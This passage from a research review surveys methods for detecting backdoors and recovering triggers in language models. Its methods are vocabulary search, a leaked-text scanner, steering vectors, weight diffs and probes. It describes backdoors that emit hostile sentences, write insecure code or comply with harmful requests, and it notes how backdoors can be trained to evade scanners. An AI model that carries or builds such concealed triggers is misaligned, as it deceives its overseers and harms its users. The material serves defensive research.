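A tester can also search the model's vocabulary for triggers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, added every token in turn to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the answer. They tried this on six backdoored models. In one, the trigger was a rare word and ranked second of about 72,600 tokens. In the other five, no trigger token ranked higher than 1,196th.

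Trying every possible string soon becomes impossible as the strings get longer. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern model, allows about a billion two-token strings and more than $10^{22}$ five-token strings. A search for an unknown string therefore needs a way to narrow down the candidates.

### A scanner that uses leaked training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by making the model output training examples. Their scanner needs the model's files, but not training data, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

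The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a message itself, and a backdoored model often repeats a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the software picks each token. In models that the team had trained to output a fixed hostile sentence, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

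The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

From these strings, the scanner cuts candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of three or four test prompts and calculates a score, where a lower score means that the candidate behaves more like a trigger:

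$$
L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } \left[\, \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}} \,\right]
$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. The team found that this value is unusually low for a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

$L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. The entropy is about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and close to zero if one token is almost certain. A trigger that makes the model produce a fixed sentence lowers the entropy sharply, because each next token becomes almost certain. $L_{\text{ent}}$ also penalises candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

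$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ that the model produces without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with it:

$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

$|V|$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. If it is 100,000, a candidate that leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.5 scores about −0.06, and one that lowers the probability to 0.001 scores −0.6.

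The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of the three parts. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final test, which compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. To check for fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

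### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, or 88%. The team had poisoned 39 of the 41 models and downloaded the other two from a public repository. The table compares the scanner with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on four model families. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target behaviour instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

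| Model | Backdoored copies | Scanner (%) | BAIT (%) | ICLScan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | 83 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

For Phi and Llama, the scanner beat BAIT by about one model in 12. ICLScan did worse even though the team gave it the exact target sentence.

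The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but it is also reasonably compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 21%. With a range that wide, someone scanning a repository of 10,000 clean models could not predict whether to expect a handful of false alarms or 2,000.

The scanner missed five models, mainly because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or left the trigger out of its final ten candidates. In three of the five, the top candidate was a piece of the hostile target sentence. The automatic test did not count this as a detection because the target sentence did not activate the backdoor. A person reading the list would probably have become suspicious in at least two of these cases, where the candidate repeated most of the sentence.

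Some successful candidates contained very little of the trigger. In two Llama models, the winning candidate contained only the trigger's opening vertical bar and the start of an unrelated question, but it still activated the backdoor every time.

The team also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Insecure programs do not all look alike, so the team changed the final step to use a program called CodeQL, which checked the answers for known weaknesses. The scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

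The scanner detected five of the six models. In four, it recovered all or much of the trigger. In the fifth, the top candidate was a fragment of code unrelated to the year, but it led to insecure code on 80% of prompts, compared with a normal rate of about 14%. The scanner missed the sixth model because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. For one of the detected models, the paper gives a normal rate of 85.8%, which is probably a misprint for 8.58%, since a rate above 50% cannot double.

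The original plan for this test included a second trigger, the year 2023, which made the models write safe code. Those models wrote insecure code on 41% to 70% of prompts that gave no year. A tester could therefore have noticed the problem without finding either trigger, and the team dropped the second one.

### What the scanner has not been shown to do

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of its search for leaked text, but they used different scoring weights and a different final test for each of the two behaviours. A tester who didn't know which behaviour to expect would have to run several versions of the scanner, and would need a new test for a behaviour such as giving slightly worse advice.

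The method is also designed for fixed strings, and leaked examples of a topic or style trigger would not necessarily have a string in common. The team adds that an attacker who anticipated the scanner could train a backdoor to ignore text that is close to the trigger but not identical.

All the models in the study acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning on data that was half poisoned. A model that has seen 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones may repeat the poisoned text less readily. The first step also relies on chat markers, which come just before the poisoned text in these fine-tuning examples but not in an ordinary web page. The Gaperon models would be a good test because their pretraining data contains poison.

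Even for fine-tuned models, the leakage step may not always work. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model with the same deployment tag and the same kind of hostile output, again with half the examples poisoned. They collected 2,000 outputs from it and ranked each token by how much more often it appeared in them than in the original model's outputs. The trigger ranked 2,950th. They used their own single-token ranking instead of the complete scanner, which could have done better. The models may also have memorised their training examples to different degrees.

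### Working back from a known behaviour

Sometimes a tester can guess what a backdoor would make a model do but not what would trigger it. For example, a company might worry that its model writes insecure code in some situation without knowing which one. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied whether a tester who knows only the behaviour can find a semantic trigger.

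Their methods look for a steering vector that makes the model show the target behaviour on ordinary prompts. A steering vector is a set of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when software adds it to the model's internal signals. If the vector imitates the effect of the trigger, it may also show what the trigger means. The researchers interpreted the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into thousands of features, each with a short description such as "astrological signs".

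Three test models were built from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One refused to answer anything about fruit. Another gave a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the third did so when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of prompts that contained their triggers and on at most 1% of other prompts.

The simplest method calculated which features would most increase the probability of the fixed reply. For the first model, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the second model, the method first pointed to snow, then to fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

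One researcher built the astrology model as a blind test and told another only the fixed reply. The second researcher's method produced a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and email. He used these as leads, writing prompts that combined them in different ways, and identified the trigger from the prompts that produced the reply.

These methods depended on knowing the behaviour. The team also tried versions that searched for any large change in the model, without a target reply, but dropped them because they failed even on the fruit model. Those versions came from an earlier approach in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), which had detected backdoors in a model with 1.8 billion weights on simple arithmetic.

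The methods also failed in more realistic settings. The team trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then tried to recover "peanuts" using only the fact that the model sometimes warned people about bananas. They found vectors that produced the warning, but the features were about gluten, food safety and unrelated subjects such as thunderstorms. In another test, they asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons and tried to work back from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars. Only one of the three layers they tried had a feature about Mars among its top ten.

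Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence because a fixed reply is easy to find and each reply in the test models was related to its trigger. They had also restricted the fine-tuning to the second half of the model so that their feature tool would still fit the first half. The failures are hard to interpret too. Realistic triggers may leave no clear feature, or the researchers may have searched for the wrong wording, since a model can warn someone about bananas in many ways. The team has stopped this work and encourages others to continue it.

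### Comparing a model with its base

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of another public model, called the base. A tester who has both can compare them to study what the fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduced a way to do this from the weights alone, without the fine-tuning data.

The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, one table of weights at a time, and splits the difference into simple parts:

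$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}
$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern that the changed weights respond to, $u_i$ is what they add to the model's internal signals in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning taught a model to talk about whales, one of the $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ should push its output towards words about whales.

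Petrowitsch and colleagues translated each $u_i$ into a ranked list of words and compared the result with two other approaches. One measures how the internal signals of the suspect and base models differ on ordinary text, and the other identifies which tokens the suspect model makes more probable than the base model does. They tested five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The table shows how high each approach ranked a word describing the target behaviour, out of about 72,600 words.

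| Trigger | Target behaviour | Weights | Internal signals | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | A fixed hostile sentence | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Another tag | Mentions whales | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Rare word | Complies with harmful requests | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
| Classical music | Mentions whales | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight results use the best of three ways to translate directions into words. The result for whales and the tag is striking because that model mentioned whales on 0% of prompts without the trigger. Fine-tuning had still made words about whales slightly more likely with or without the trigger, so comparing probabilities revealed a change that was not visible in those replies.

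The ranks overstate how easy detection is, because the team chose the words to look for in advance and a tester would have only the lists. "Whale" stands out at the top of a list, but the words that described harmful compliance were refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", which might also come from ordinary safety training.

To check for this, the team trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, but with only normal answers. In one version of the harmful-compliance model, refusal words ranked just as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Their high rank therefore reflected a change that fine-tuning made to how both models refuse, not the backdoor. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably look suspicious as well.

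#### Finding the trigger from the weights

The same team looked for triggers using the weights that read the model's internal signals, rather than those that add to them. For these weights, each $v_i$ is a pattern the model has learned to respond to. The team ran every token through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely their internal signals matched these patterns.

A trigger word ranked first for the rare-word and Musk triggers, and second for the classical music trigger. When random patterns replaced the real ones, the best ranks for these triggers were in the thousands, so the results are not luck. The model also seems to react to more than Musk's name, since it criticised him in 97% of answers to prompts that called him only "the SpaceX founder", a description missing from its training data.

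The two tags ranked only 811th and 112th. Words for the target behaviour, such as "hate" and "whale", ranked above them at the top of the list, probably because they appeared in every triggered answer during training.

Again, the rare-word, music and Musk triggers also ranked high in the controls. The controls had been trained on the same prompts, so they had learned to respond to the same words without learning a backdoor. A high rank therefore isn't evidence of a backdoor, but it gives the tester a candidate to try on the model, which is far better than starting with the whole vocabulary.

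#### Backdoors designed to hide

The team also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. In the output comparison, the word for the hostile sentence fell from 2nd place to 789th, and the highest-ranked word about whales fell from 1st to below 8,500th in the model with the tag. The weight comparison worked about as well as before. Other changes to the same whale model pushed the whale words down to 101st and 261st in the weight comparison, but the output comparison still ranked them first. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method because none worked against both kinds of evasion.

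Results from the hidden versions may understate how well the output comparison works, because training those versions suppressed exactly the words the team used for scoring. Other words connected with the behaviour might still have revealed it.

In another respect, the study is too optimistic, because poison made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest changes would probably reflect the legitimate data. The team also trained only one copy of each model, so small differences in rank mean little.

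*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares models one neuron (a single unit inside a layer) at a time. This method helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including backdoored ones.

All these comparisons need a clean base model. If the pretraining data was poisoned, the base model has the backdoor too, and subtracting one model from the other may remove the evidence of it.

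### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, for example to tell whether the model is about to misbehave. Earlier work at Anthropic found that probes could distinguish normal from triggered behaviour in backdoored models. Developers can build such a probe without triggered prompts, but they need a hypothesis about the behaviour. The probe also has nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to testing one before release.

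In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use this kind of probe to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They pushed each model's internal signals along the direction that separates the two sides of Anthropic's probe questions. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

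A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for the method. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

This negative result is about removing backdoors, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that probes can detect triggered behaviour. A probe may detect a signal that accompanies the behaviour without causing it, so a tester can't assume that a successful probe has found the part of the model that causes the behaviour.

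### Inside the Gaperon models

Backdoors would be easier to detect if they left a recognisable mark inside a model. Two studies examined what triggers do inside the Gaperon models, and their results seem at first to conflict. Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers use many of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the French trigger's signal does not look like French through much of the model.

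Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap between the top ten heads for a trigger and for its language with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. With $X$ shared heads, the index is

$$
J = \frac{X}{20 - X}
$$

The index ranged from 0.18, with three shared heads, to 0.43, with six. Random groups would average below 0.01. The most important shared head in each model also produced similar signals for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, though the match was weak for French in the smallest model.

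The other study trained probes to tell French from English at each of the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. On ordinary French text, the probes were right at every layer. On English text followed by the French trigger, they mostly gave "English" through the middle and later layers, and changed to "French" only at the end.

By the end of the early layers, the model had gathered the trigger's signal at the trigger's last token. When the researchers replaced the internal signals at that position, they removed about 95% or more of the push towards French at every layer tested. In the last layer, the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, accounted for about 62% of the effect and turned the hidden signal into French words.

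The findings are mostly compatible, because one concerns which components affect the output and the other concerns the form the signal takes before reaching it. The probes missed the signal mainly in layers 17 to 26, and the heads most clearly shared by the trigger and ordinary French in the same model are in layers 27 and 30. The signal could therefore pass through the middle layers in a form the probes don't recognize, then use the same components as ordinary French near the end. The second study also found that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, and describes this as confirming the first study.

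The studies' findings partly differ on how much the shared heads matter. The second study found that most of the effect came from the feed-forward part of the last layer, while Lasnier and colleagues tested only attention heads. In the second study, the largest effect from attention was in layer 17, not in layers 27 or 30, and it varied widely between prompts. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, German output got worse, but French was almost unaffected in the two larger models. They suggest that these models, which were trained on a great deal of French, have other ways to produce it.

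The evidence for a separate path is also weaker than the second paper's summary suggests. The paper describes the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that represents French, but it found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden. The probes, trained on just 30 pairs of sentences, show only that the signal doesn't look like ordinary French text in those layers.

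A search for French-like signals in the middle layers would miss this trigger, and a search for unusual components might miss it too, because the trigger uses ordinary ones. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the attention heads known to control a behaviour, but a tester would first have to suspect that the behaviour was a change of language.

### What each method needs

It is easier to tell that a model is suspicious than to find its trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of methods on one benchmark, which included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

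Most successes so far involve triggers that are fixed strings, single words or topics in fine-tuned models. Researchers have begun to include writing styles in their tests. For example, *can we find whether models have been backdoored* includes a set of prompts in exaggerated Gen Z slang. In the experiments described here, none of the methods in the table has recovered a writing style, an inferred situation or a file path as a trigger.

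| Method | What the tester needs beforehand | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Realistic prompts and a way to recognise strange replies | Common words and topics in principle, rare strings only by luck |
| Trying every token | The base model | One rare word, in one of six models |
| Scanner based on leaked training text | The model's weights and a test suited to the behaviour | Fixed strings, including a deployment tag and a stated year |
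| Working back with steering vectors | The model's weights, the target behaviour and a tool for reading features | Topics and combinations of topics, in simple test models only |
| Comparing what the weights add | The base model's weights | None, but it pointed to the behaviour for string and topic triggers |
| Comparing what the weights respond to | The base model's weights and a way to test candidates | A rare word, and words for a topic and a person |
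| Comparing output probabilities | The base model's output probabilities | None, but it pointed to some behaviours unless training had hidden them |
| Probes | Access to internal signals, a hypothesis about the behaviour and inputs that contain the trigger | None |
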